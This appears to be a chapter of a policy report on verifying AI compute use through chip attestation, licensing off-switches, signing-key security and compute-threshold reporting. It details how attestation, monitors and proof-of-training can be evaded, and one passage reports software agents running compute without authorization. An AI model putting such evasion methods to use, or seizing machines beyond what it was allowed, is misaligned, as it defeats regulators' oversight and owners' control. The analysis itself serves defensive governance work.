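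These schemes suit a small job, such as testing one model on a neutral machine. They are less suitable for monitoring a whole industry, because the biggest cloud companies also train and run advanced AI, so a regulator would want to check them too. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that a technician, a supplier or a government with legal powers could get the brief access that DDRop requires. Concern for its reputation might keep a cloud company from cheating customers, but not from obeying its own government.

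The flexHEG design protects the machine itself by putting the processor and its memory in an enclosure with an alarm. The physical attacks in the table all use a device placed between the two, so an attacker would have to get inside without triggering the alarm. The enclosure doesn't stop software-only attacks such as Fabricked, and Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof enclosures for servers among the problems that still need research. Some physical protection has reached the market. In November 2026 AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal AI Edge chips, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, but those are not the large chips that train frontier models.

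If the enclosure is only tamper-evident, someone has to inspect it. Suppose an owner has tampered with 100 of 10,000 servers. An inspector who examines 300 at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 100 (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Without seals, the same inspection might find nothing, because the owner could extract a key, remove the equipment and keep using the key. Seals also have to survive ordinary repairs, or inspectors will find hundreds of broken ones with innocent explanations.

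Designers of chip controls also distinguish between breaking one chip and breaking a fleet. The distinction makes sense because a few unlocked chips cannot train a frontier model. Petrie mainly aims to stop unauthorized use of more than 10,000 chips, and the main attacker he considers is a secret private project with $1 billion. He regards a state that openly attacks chips in its possession as a more ambitious test.

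For today's TEEs, however, a fleet is not much harder to break than a single server. Reported times for the TEE.fail attack range from three to 15 minutes. Even at 15 minutes each, 10,000 servers would take 2,500 hours, or about six weeks for ten technicians. Parts for 10,000 DDRop devices would cost about $1.6 million, far less than the servers themselves. The greater obstacle may be the risk that one of the technicians tells the regulator.

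An owner might need to attack only one server. If the regulator accepts a report signed by any genuine Intel processor, the owner can use one stolen key to sign reports for the whole data center. If the regulator keeps a register of individual processors and demands a separate report from each, the owner needs every processor's key. Chuang and colleagues recommend a similar list, limited to processors in places known to be physically secure. Such a register costs little and needs no new hardware, but it has to be accurate, and an intruder who could add entries would defeat its purpose.

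### The off-switch as a target

A chip that needs a license to keep running gives attackers a new way to stop it. Petrie considers three attacks on the system that issues licenses. A thief who copies the authorizer's private key can issue unlimited licenses, which defeats the control. An attacker who destroys every copy of the key disables the chips permanently, because the matching public key is built into their circuits. An attacker who cuts the connection between the chips and the authorizer stops the chips once their allowances run out.

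The authorizer can also stop the chips by refusing to issue licenses. Petrie leaves open who should have this power, but suggests a national regulator or the members of an international agreement. If one government held the key, it could shut down data centers in every country that had bought the chips, including those that hospitals or banks rely on. An intruder who took over its licensing office could do the same.

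FlexHEG has a similar weakness. Its designers separated the tamper alarm from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. But they suggest that devices should have to install a firmware update regularly, perhaps every three months, or stop working. Whoever signs the updates could then stop every device by withholding an update, or change the rules by signing a malicious one. The designers discuss "irrevocably allowed workloads," which no later rule could forbid. These would protect ordinary users from a change of policy, but not from a device stopping for lack of an update.

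Petrie proposes to handle interrupted connections with licenses that last for days and emergency delivery by satellite or on storage devices. If licenses last seven days and renewals are spread evenly over the week, a two-day outage stops about 29 percent of the chips (2/7). Longer licenses would reduce this, but would also let a stolen chip run longer. Longer licenses don't help after a power cut, because every block starts again at zero. An attacker who could interrupt both the licensing service and a data center's power, even briefly, would stop all the chips there at once.

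To protect the key, Petrie recommends special hardware for storing it, backups in several places, and different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft does not affect them all. The amount of signing makes this harder. In one calculation he assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licenses per block per day. That comes to

10⁶ × 10³ × 2 = 2 × 10⁹ licenses a day,

or about 23,000 every second. Unless one signature can cover many blocks, the keys must be in machines that work around the clock and answer requests from all over the world. A root key that its owner takes out of a vault once a year is much easier to guard.

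Petrie also suggests that several independent parties should have to cooperate to use the keys, and Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any enforcement action. The details matter, because a rule that makes licenses hard to forge can make chips easy to stop. Suppose that *k* of *n* parties must sign each license. A thief then needs *k* keys to forge one, while someone who wants to stop the chips must silence

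*n* − *k* + 1

parties, by attack or by persuasion. With five parties and a rule that three must sign, both numbers are three. If all five must sign, forging a license takes five thefts, but any one party can shut down everyone's chips. If one signature is enough, all five would have to refuse before the chips stopped, but a single theft defeats the control. Adding parties can raise both numbers, though every new party would also have to run a signing service that is secure and always available.

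## Stolen signing keys and weakened signature methods

Location checks, attestation and chip licenses all depend on signing keys that must stay secret. Few AI rules rely on such keys yet, but web browsers, operating systems and email services have for decades. Attackers have stolen some important ones. Someone can also forge signatures without stealing the key if they find a fast enough way to solve the mathematical problem behind the signature method. In December 2026 the US government said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use.

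### Four precedents

A browser decides whether a website is genuine by checking its certificate, which a *certificate authority* has signed. In 2011 the major browsers trusted a Dutch authority called DigiNotar. An intruder got into its network in mid-June and by July 10 was issuing false certificates, including one valid for any address ending in google.com. DigiNotar's signing keys were inside hardware designed to prevent copying, and the intruder apparently never copied them. But someone had left the hardware active, so it signed whatever the compromised servers sent it.

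With the Google certificate, anyone who could intercept a user's traffic could pose as Google and read the user's mail. Browsers often check with the authority whether a certificate is still valid, so DigiNotar's server had a record of the browsers that had encountered this one. The security firm Fox-IT, which investigated the break-in, found requests from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

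DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on July 19 and revoked the false certificates it could find, but it missed the Google one and told neither the public nor the browser makers. An Iranian Gmail user exposed the Google certificate in late August after getting a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of the authorities Google used. By then the certificate had been usable for seven weeks. Fox-IT eventually counted 531 false certificates, but the intruder had controlled the servers that kept the logs, so nobody could be sure the list was complete. Browser makers therefore stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether. Many Dutch government websites used its certificates, so Microsoft delayed the change in the Netherlands for a week at the government's request. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

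The makers of Stuxnet used stolen keys of a different kind, which companies use to sign *drivers* (low-level programs that connect an operating system to hardware). Stuxnet's drivers carried a valid signature from Realtek, a Taiwanese chip company, so Windows installed them without a warning. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) dates the first signed driver to January 2010. A Belarusian antivirus company discovered Stuxnet in June. Verisign, which had issued Realtek's certificate, revoked it on July 16, nearly six months after Stuxnet's first known use of it.

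The next day, researchers at the security firm ESET identified another driver, signed with the key of a second Taiwanese company, JMicron. Verisign revoked JMicron's certificate on July 22. Both companies had offices in the same science park, but nobody has publicly established how the thieves got the keys. Issuing new certificates was easy, but revoking the old ones did not remove Stuxnet from computers it had already infected and had little effect on attackers who had a second key ready.

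In February 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and published two of its code-signing certificates along with their private keys. Nvidia learned of the theft quickly because the group boasted about it. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them because Microsoft had made an exception for old certificates to keep old hardware working. Within days, other criminals were using the keys to make malicious programs look like Nvidia's. Administrators could block the certificates, but this risked blocking genuine old drivers too. Lapsus$ had demanded that Nvidia remove a limit that slowed cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards, so criminals have already attacked a chipmaker to try to remove a restriction on its chips.

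In May 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China began using a stolen Microsoft signing key to read other people's email. The group used the key to forge *tokens*, signed data that a mail server accepts as proof that a user has logged in. The key, created in 2016, was meant only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw made the servers accept it for business and government accounts too. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, found in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the group had entered the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department runs the chip export controls. The group took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

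The State Department discovered the intrusion on June 15 through an alert its staff had written, which relied on detailed logs that Microsoft provided only to customers on a more expensive plan. The intruders had been in some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Microsoft replaced the key within weeks of the State Department's warning. After investigating 46 hypotheses, it still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. The theft may have happened years earlier. Microsoft should have retired the key in 2021, but it had stopped replacing its consumer keys by hand after one replacement caused an outage, and it had no system for replacing them automatically.

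Someone other than the key's owner exposed the forgery or theft in each of these four cases: a Gmail user, an antivirus company, a customer's security staff and, in one of them, the thieves themselves. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) describes a later case in which a security researcher reported the compromise of private keys belonging to eight subordinate authorities of eMudhra, an Indian company. A regulator should therefore not expect a chipmaker to be the first to notice when someone forges its signatures.

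### The warnings of December 2026

Most digital signatures depend on one of two mathematical problems. RSA is secure only while nobody can factor very large numbers efficiently. *Elliptic-curve* signatures rely on a calculation that takes a moment in one direction, from the secret number to the public one, but is thought to be infeasible in reverse. On a curve of *n* bits, the best published general method for reversing it takes about

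2^(*n*/2) steps.

That is 2¹²⁸ steps for P-256, a widely used curve, and 2¹⁹² for the larger P-384. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve both problems much faster. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* therefore promotes algorithms designed to resist such attacks. NIST, the US standards body, has standardized several, including ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

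On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said that AI companies had told the government about findings that affect the security of some of today's cryptography. They added that the findings "do not present an immediate and widespread threat," according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The NSA separately told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. It also told them to find and remove several older methods that it does not currently approve for those networks, some of which are widely used to secure websites and sign software. The NSA did not say that anyone had broken these older methods. It suggested larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap.

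Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods, and they plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of schedule. The NSA had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. He too saw no immediate threat, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

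None of these statements identified the affected algorithms or gave the cost of an attack. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026) inferred from the NSA's list that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, while RSA and P-384 might be adequate for now. Cook (2026) wrote in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* that the rumors of an attack had become more detailed by December 5, but still called them rumors. Some coverage went further than the evidence. Under the headline *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, Tangermann (2026) acknowledged that no AI company had publicly announced such a breakthrough. Experts interviewed by Geller (2026) for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption,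 though they still advised businesses to change algorithms quickly.

The best public evidence for Valsorda's reading is Google's announcement on December 3 that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' keys on the P-256 curve from March 15, 2027. Visitors to a website that depends on such a key will then see a full-page warning. Google cited only "increased urgency" and drew no connection with the AI companies' findings, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Chrome sperrt ab März Zertifikate mit P-256-CA*. But the change places a heavy burden on Google itself. Its own certificate authority accounts for about two-thirds of the affected certificates, according to *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* by Hurst (2026), who founded that authority. Google would be unlikely to take on that burden at three months' notice if it thought the danger was remote.

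Switching to P-384 could help if someone found a method that broke an *n*-bit key in only 2^(*n*/4) steps. Breaking a P-256 key would then take 2⁶⁴ steps, which a rich attacker could manage. A P-384 key would take 2⁹⁶, about four billion times as many. Nobody has published such a method. A quantum computer would threaten both curves, so the larger curve is only a temporary solution.

### Changing a browser and changing a chip

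Hurst found 340 authority certificates with P-256 keys, belonging to eight of the 43 companies whose certificates Chrome trusts. About 23 percent of all unexpired web certificates depend on them, or 25 percent by Google's count. Chrome's deadline, 102 days after the announcement, is very short for so large a change but realistic, because nearly all of those web certificates will expire before then and the authorities can issue replacements from P-384 or RSA keys. Google distributes the new rule in an ordinary browser update, and most website owners will not have to do anything.

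A chip may stay in use for five years or more without such a replacement. When a signature method weakens, the effect on the chip depends on whether it signs messages or checks them.

In attestation and location checks, the chip signs a message and the regulator verifies the signature. The regulator can stop accepting a weak signature method in a day by changing its own software, but it then needs another way to recognize the chips. Until it acts, signatures may be easy to forge. If the mathematics behind the method were broken, an attacker could calculate a chip's secret key from the public key in its certificate, without touching the chip. A smuggler could do this for chips already in China and use ordinary computers in Malaysia to answer the checks in their place.

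The chip itself checks the signatures on licenses and firmware updates. A weak signature method is much worse here, because the regulator cannot make the chip refuse a forged message. If someone calculated the secret key that authorizes licenses in Petrie's off-switch, nobody could revoke that key without replacing the chips, because the matching public key is part of their circuits. Replacing 100,000 chips would cost $3.75 billion at $37,500 each, the average price of the chips smuggled to Russia through India.

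The NSA gave a similar warning about equipment in general. Some protections stay in a device for its whole working life, so equipment bought without quantum-resistant protection may have to be replaced later at great expense (Sabin, 2026, *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*). A June 2026 executive order requires the most important federal systems to have post-quantum signatures by 2031. A data center that buys chips at the end of 2026 might still be using them in 2031.

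### Signature methods in current AI hardware

The processors and AI chips that now offer attestation use elliptic curves, but not all the same one. Nvidia puts a P-384 identity key into each H100 at the factory. AMD's SEV-SNP also signs its reports with P-384, and AMD's keys higher in the chain use 4,096-bit RSA. Intel's SGX and TDX use P-256 for both the attestation reports and the certificates behind them. If Valsorda is right, Intel's system is therefore the most exposed of the three. Chrome's deadline doesn't cover Intel's attestation certificates, because Intel issues them through its own certificate authority, which is outside the list that browsers use.

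Manufacturers could probably replace some of these methods on existing hardware. Intel's and AMD's processors calculate their attestation keys from a secret inside the chip, so new firmware might calculate a post-quantum key from the same secret. The manufacturer would then have to certify the new key. If it has a record of each chip's secret, it can calculate which key the chip should have. Otherwise, the chip must sign the new key with the old one. That signature is reliable only until someone can forge it, so the manufacturer would have to finish the change before then.

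The first check at startup is harder to replace. A chip typically starts by running a small program that is fixed at manufacture and cannot be updated. This program verifies the firmware's signature before running it. If an attacker can forge a signature that the program accepts, the chip will run the attacker's firmware, which could then bypass any newer signature method the manufacturer has added.

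New designs can avoid this problem. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra, an open design for a chip's root of trust. Its first version used P-384, with *hash-based signatures* as an option for firmware, and its second added circuits for ML-DSA. On phones, Android 17 is adding quantum-resistant signatures to its startup process, according to *Chrome's March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (Pogorelec, 2026).

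The two replacements suit different jobs. ML-DSA can sign an unlimited number of messages, but each signature in its strongest version is 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for P-384. Petrie's example of a million chips required 2 billion licenses a day. Signing them with ML-DSA would produce about 9.3 terabytes of signatures a day, compared with 0.19 terabytes with P-384. Checking ML-DSA signatures also takes more circuitry, which matters in a design that puts thousands of tiny security blocks on each chip.

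A hash-based signature can be checked with little more than a circuit for calculating hashes, and its security does not depend on newer mathematics. But each key can safely sign only a fixed number of messages. One of the larger standard sizes allows 2²⁵, or about 34 million. A manufacturer that signs a few firmware updates a year needs far fewer, but Petrie's licensing service would use them all in 24 minutes. Designers can get more signatures by chaining many keys together, but each signature is then longer.

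Relying on ML-DSA alone also carries a risk, because it is based on *structured lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and these may prove easier to attack than expected. Days before the government's warning, Anthropic reported that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers said the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. Anthropic agreed that the result has no practical consequences today but said it lowers the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices. A regulator choosing a signature method for a chip that will be in use until 2032 has to consider the attacks that AI models might find before then.

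### Preparing for the loss of a key

Replacing keys on a schedule, or *rotation*, limits how long a thief can use a stolen key. If an authority replaces its key every 90 days and a theft is equally likely at any time, the stolen key has on average 45 days left. Microsoft's key was seven years old when Storm-0558 used it. But rotation is useless if the systems that check signatures keep accepting old keys, as Windows did with Nvidia's expired certificates. It also doesn't stop an intruder who is still inside the network and can use each new key. A chip cannot rotate the secret built into it, but a manufacturer can rotate the keys it uses to certify chips. A regulator can also rotate the keys it uses to sign orders, if the chips can be updated to accept the new ones.

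Key rotation must also be automatic and well rehearsed, or operators will avoid it for fear of an outage, as Microsoft did. An outage in a licensing system would be worse than one in a mail service, because every chip that missed the change would stop working.

False certificates can be revoked individually only if they can be identified. DigiNotar could not produce a complete list of its false certificates, so browser makers had to reject the genuine ones too. If a chipmaker lost control of its root key in the same way, a regulator would have to choose between rejecting reports from every honest data center and accepting reports that might be forged. Using a different key for each batch of chips, as Petrie suggests, would limit the problem to fewer chips. With 50 batches of 20,000 chips, losing one batch key would put 2 percent of the million chips in doubt.

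After the DigiNotar case, engineers at Google developed *Certificate Transparency*, a system of public logs for web certificates. An authority submits each certificate to a log that allows additions but no deletions, and Chrome rejects a certificate without evidence that it is in the logs. A bank can watch the logs and discover that someone has issued a certificate in its name. Each log combines its entries in a tree of hashes, so changing an old entry would change the hash at the top. Proving that one certificate is among a billion takes about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. The logs also allowed Hurst to measure the effect of Chrome's plan within a day.

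Chipmakers could log every certificate they issue to a chip. If a company has made 1,000,000 chips and the log contains 1,000,500 certificates, a regulator knows 500 certificates need an explanation. The log could contain only hashes of the certificates, so that outsiders could not identify individual chips, though they could still see how many the company makes. The regulator would have to refuse any chip whose certificate is not in the log, since a thief who signs certificates with a stolen key has no reason to log them.

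Private records can also expose forged credentials. The Cyber Safety Review Board noted that Google records every login credential it issues in a database, so it can recognize one that it never issued. Storm-0558 made its tokens outside Microsoft's systems, and such a check could have exposed them even though their signatures were valid.

Logs also protect old evidence. Suppose a data center signs its compute records with P-256 in 2027, and an attack on P-256 becomes practical in 2030. Anyone able to carry out the attack could then forge a record and date it 2027. But if the data center had entered a hash of the real record in a public log in 2027, the forgery would not match it. This works even if every signature method used in 2027 has been broken, as long as the hash function is still secure and several independent parties kept copies of the log.

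As Petrie suggests, several parties can share control of a key through *threshold signing*. Each holder calculates part of the signature with their own share of the key, so the complete key never exists in one place. This would not have protected DigiNotar if every holder had automatically signed whatever its servers requested. Each holder has to check independently that a request is legitimate, preferably with different software. People can do this for a root key that is used a few times a year, but they cannot review 23,000 licenses a second.

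Finally, the system has to survive the failure of the root itself. A chip could require two signatures on every firmware update, one from an elliptic-curve key and one from a hash-based key. An attacker would then have to defeat both, so the chip would remain protected if one method failed, even if nobody could update it. Chrome already combines an elliptic curve with ML-KEM in this way when it agrees on keys with a website. Manufacturers could also build in a spare public key and have different people keep the matching secret key offline. Engineers call the ability to change methods quickly *cryptographic agility*. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes it as a better measure of readiness than faith in any one algorithm. But the mechanism for changing methods needs strong protection too, because an attacker who controls it can install a method they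 know how to break.

Even a planned root key change takes a long time. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, intended to replace the root key that protects them in October 2017. It postponed the change by a year because too many networks were not ready. The old key was still secure at the time. A regulator that relied on chips would need to decide in advance who may declare a root key invalid, how long honest chip owners would have to switch to a new one, and how inspectors would check data centers in the meantime.

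## Reporting how much compute is used

Some laws already include compute thresholds, which work without a signing key in any chip. A developer estimates how many operations it used to train a model and takes on extra duties if the total exceeds the threshold. Legislators chose compute because it is a rough guide to a model's abilities and a developer can estimate it before anyone tests the model.

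### The rules in force

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk." Its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. According to the news site PPC Land, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold or being expected to, and must include its estimate of the compute and how it made that estimate. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the notice may be due before training is complete. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

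California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers above this threshold to publish a transparency report with each new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments.

A 2023 federal executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) surveys threshold rules and includes no federal replacement.

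### Estimating the number

For most large language models, the usual estimate of training compute is

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when training corrects it. A model with 5 × 10¹¹ parameters and 4 × 10¹³ tokens therefore takes

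6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations,

which is above both thresholds.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also let a developer calculate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and their *utilization*, the share of that speed they reached. An H100 chip can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 50 percent utilization, the example model would need about 28,100 H100s for 100 days.

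Utilization is the easiest of these numbers to understate. If the developer claimed 41 percent, the total would fall to 0.98 × 10²⁶, just under California's threshold, even if it reported the number of chips and the dates correctly. The European Commission accepts an estimate that is accurate to within 30 percent in the developer's "best judgement." That margin is reasonable for a forecast made before training ends, but in this example an error of only 18 percent is enough to get under the threshold. A regulator who also knew the number of parameters and training tokens could catch the discrepancy, as long as those numbers were true.

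A developer can also lower the total it reports by relabeling compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, compute used to generate private training data counts, even if the developer discards the data. Compute used for failed experiments doesn't count, nor does compute used to train a larger model that the developer distills into the new one. A developer could pass off part of the real training run as a failed experiment without changing its usage logs.

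### What could support the report

| Evidence | Computer that must be honest | Cost of a false entry |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The developer's own | Changing one number, plus the risk of a fine |
| Cloud customer records | The cloud provider's billing system | A false identity or several accounts, or an accomplice at the provider |
| Usage logs | The chips and the servers that collect their logs | Little for an owner who controls both |
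| Proof of training | The chips that record snapshots and the machines that repeat the training | Possibly more than the training itself, if the checks work |

Current law relies on developers to report their own compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check these reports. The main deterrent to misreporting is punishment. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine is €1.2 billion. But if the company thought it had only a 2 percent chance of being caught, the expected fine would be €24 million, which might be less than the cost of delaying a release. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to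 *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

California doesn't require the transparency report to include a compute figure. A developer that wrongly places itself below the threshold can publish nothing, and so can an honest developer of a small model. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after, and consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

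A cloud provider's records are better evidence because a second company keeps them, and it already tracks which chips each customer used and for how long so that it can bill them. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Providers would also have to verify each customer's identity, ownership and intended use of the chips. The revoked federal order included identity checks for foreign customers.

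A customer could avoid the warning by using several providers. If it divided the example run equally among five, each would see only 24 percent of California's threshold. Splitting a run this way is inefficient because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but better methods of distributed training are making it easier. The records also don't cover developers that own their data centers, including some of the largest cloud companies, so no second company has records to check their reports against.

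Usage logs could cover those data centers too. H100s already have counters for operations, memory use and power, but the manufacturer built them for debugging, and an owner can access them through the firmware. Even accurate counters don't always reveal what a chip was doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used such data to identify training with 98.2 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest workloads when the researchers disguised them.

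A power meter that the owner cannot reach could be used to check the logs. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, which makes a data center's power use rise and fall. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the best disguise hid this rhythm in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but the meter still detected at least 87 percent of such runs over a day. In small-scale tests, that disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same training result by 93 to 267 percent. The researchers had no measurements from a real data center.

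Even a meter that works correctly can miss hidden training if its setup depends on a dishonest owner. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a monitor that learns what permitted work looks like from a recording of a chip's electric current. In a test, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training. But if the owner secretly trains a model during the original recording, the monitor may treat training as normal and never raise an alarm.

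With reliable logs, a data center would not have to explain every hour of chip use to rule out a forbidden training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting," in which a data center declares its work, lets inspectors check samples, and shows that too little chip time remains for a forbidden run. Suppose a site with 100,000 H100s reports on 100 days of use, or 10 million chip-days. At 50 percent utilization, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.3 million chip-days, so the site must explain at least 77 percent of its chip time. For the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, it must explain nearly 98 percent. A lower threshold therefore requires much more accurate records.

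### Proof of training

A developer could also prove what it trained. The best-known design is by Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, and works roughly as follows:

1. Before training, the developer fixes its settings and the order of its data. The chips log a hash of this plan, so the developer cannot quietly change it later.
2. At random moments, each chip's firmware takes a snapshot of the weights in its memory and stores a hash of it. If the moments were predictable, the developer could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.
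3. The developer keeps a *transcript* of the run, which includes the data, the settings and full copies of the weights at regular intervals.
4. An inspector picks chips at random, looks for signs of tampering and collects the hashes.
5. The developer must produce a transcript that explains each snapshot. On an isolated cluster that both sides trust, the inspector's software repeats a few stretches of the training and compares the results with the saved weights.

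Inspectors need to check only a few chips to catch a large run. Suppose that the example run used 28,100 of a company's 100,000 chips, and that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. Only snapshots from the last 17 days show a model that has passed 10²⁶ operations. Each chip in the run has a 1 − *e*^(−1.67) ≈ 0.81 probability of having taken such a snapshot, so the probability that a randomly chosen company chip has one is 0.281 × 0.81 ≈ 0.23. Inspecting nine chips gives a 90 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.77⁹). Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could watch for runs of about 10²⁵ operations among ten million chips worldwide, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

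These numbers assume that the chips record accurately and that nobody can forge a transcript. Shavit expected a determined owner to defeat a chip's own protections, but thought most attacks would leave physical damage that inspectors could find. Some attacks on server processors since 2025 make this less reassuring, because they used equipment that an owner could remove before an inspection. Shavit would also exempt some chips from monitoring, because nobody had a reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing such as climate modeling.

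Forgery is possible partly because two honest runs of the same training never match exactly, so the checker has to accept small differences. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), on which Shavit built, aimed to stop forgeries that take less compute than honest training. But a developer hiding an illegal run knows the real transcript and might willingly use twice the run's compute to produce a convincing false one. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) combines several tests, some from earlier work, such as looking for odd jumps in the model's error rate. Together, the tests address every attack published by then, but they don't rule out new ones. Inspectors could keep some tests secret, which would make forgery riskier because the developer has to commit to a transcript before knowing how they will check it.

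Stronger forms of proof are still difficult to use. According to *OVIG* (2026), it is hard to repeat a computation exactly on systems optimized for speed, and cryptographic proofs require too much computation for routine training of large models. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a hash of all data that enters or leaves the data center, which avoids relying on the chips. The developer would later have to match this record to its declared work.

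### False figures, hijacked accounts and unauthorized agents

A developer that understates how much compute it used controls nearly all the evidence described so far, except the cloud provider's records and any outside meter. Better protection against hackers doesn't help, because the developer already has access to the evidence it controls.

If a thief trains or runs a model on hijacked cloud accounts, the log records the chip use correctly but attributes it to the wrong user. At 50 percent utilization, reaching even the EU's lower threshold would take about 5.6 million H100-hours, or $11 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The account's owner would probably notice the bill and, unlike a dishonest developer, would have good reason to complain. Spreading the work over 1,000 accounts would reduce each bill to $11,000, but the chips would then be poorly connected and much less useful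 for training.

Running a stolen model is far cheaper than training one. Sixteen H100s have enough memory for a one-terabyte model, and a month's use would cost about $23,000. That use would fall below any compute threshold. Identity checks might catch it, but not if the thief hijacks an account that has already passed them. The provider would then have to notice a change in the account's behavior, such as a small design firm suddenly renting AI servers at night.

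Software agents can also use machines without authorization, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. In such cases the owner and the account may both be genuine, but nobody decided to run the job. If agents took over 1 percent of a site with 100,000 H100s for 100 days, they could perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the EU threshold. The company's report would be wrong even though nobody at the company had lied. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring a named person to approve every large job, and by keeping the logs where the agents cannot edit them.

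Compute thresholds are therefore fairly robust against outside hackers. Developers of frontier models are known companies, and the 28,100 chips in the example would need roughly 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide from an electricity supplier or a satellite. An intruder who deleted a developer's notice from the Commission's system would not cancel the developer's duties, and the developer could send the notice again. The weak point is that the company keeps the logs itself and could alter them.

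### Compute spent after the main training run

Developers now use large amounts of compute to improve models after *pre-training*, the first and traditionally largest stage. Some of it goes into reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is trained to favor the successful ones. California's threshold explicitly includes reinforcement learning, and the EU's covers everything meant to improve a model before release. But much of the compute in reinforcement learning is spent generating answers, which someone reading billing records could easily mistake for serving customers. Reinforcement learning also weakens Shavit's scheme, because the developer cannot commit to training data that the model has not yet produced.

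Models also use compute for inference, and they use more when they reason for longer or make many attempts at one problem. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari points out that none of the surveyed thresholds covers inference compute. He suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once might need only 10²⁴ in a model that can use more compute on each answer. The second model would be well below both thresholds. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of four inference operations to each training operation, and proposes a measure that combines the two. A developer can estimate its training compute in advance, but it cannot know how much compute its customers will use for inference.

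This undermines the argument that it is easy to identify who must report. Anyone with an open or stolen model can use more compute for inference, including through hijacked accounts. Rules that covered this would depend much more on cloud providers checking their customers and noticing when someone has taken over an account.

Some treaty proposals now limit more than total training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. Their limits on total training compute range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, and one adds a separate limit of 10²³ for post-training. Two also cap the combined speed of a group of chips, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. An inspector could check a speed limit by counting chips, without relying on logs, and the limit would apply to both training and inference. But it would also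 restrict a large data center that only served customers, and it would not affect a thief with sixteen chips.

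## Nuclear inspectors and equipment that neither side trusts

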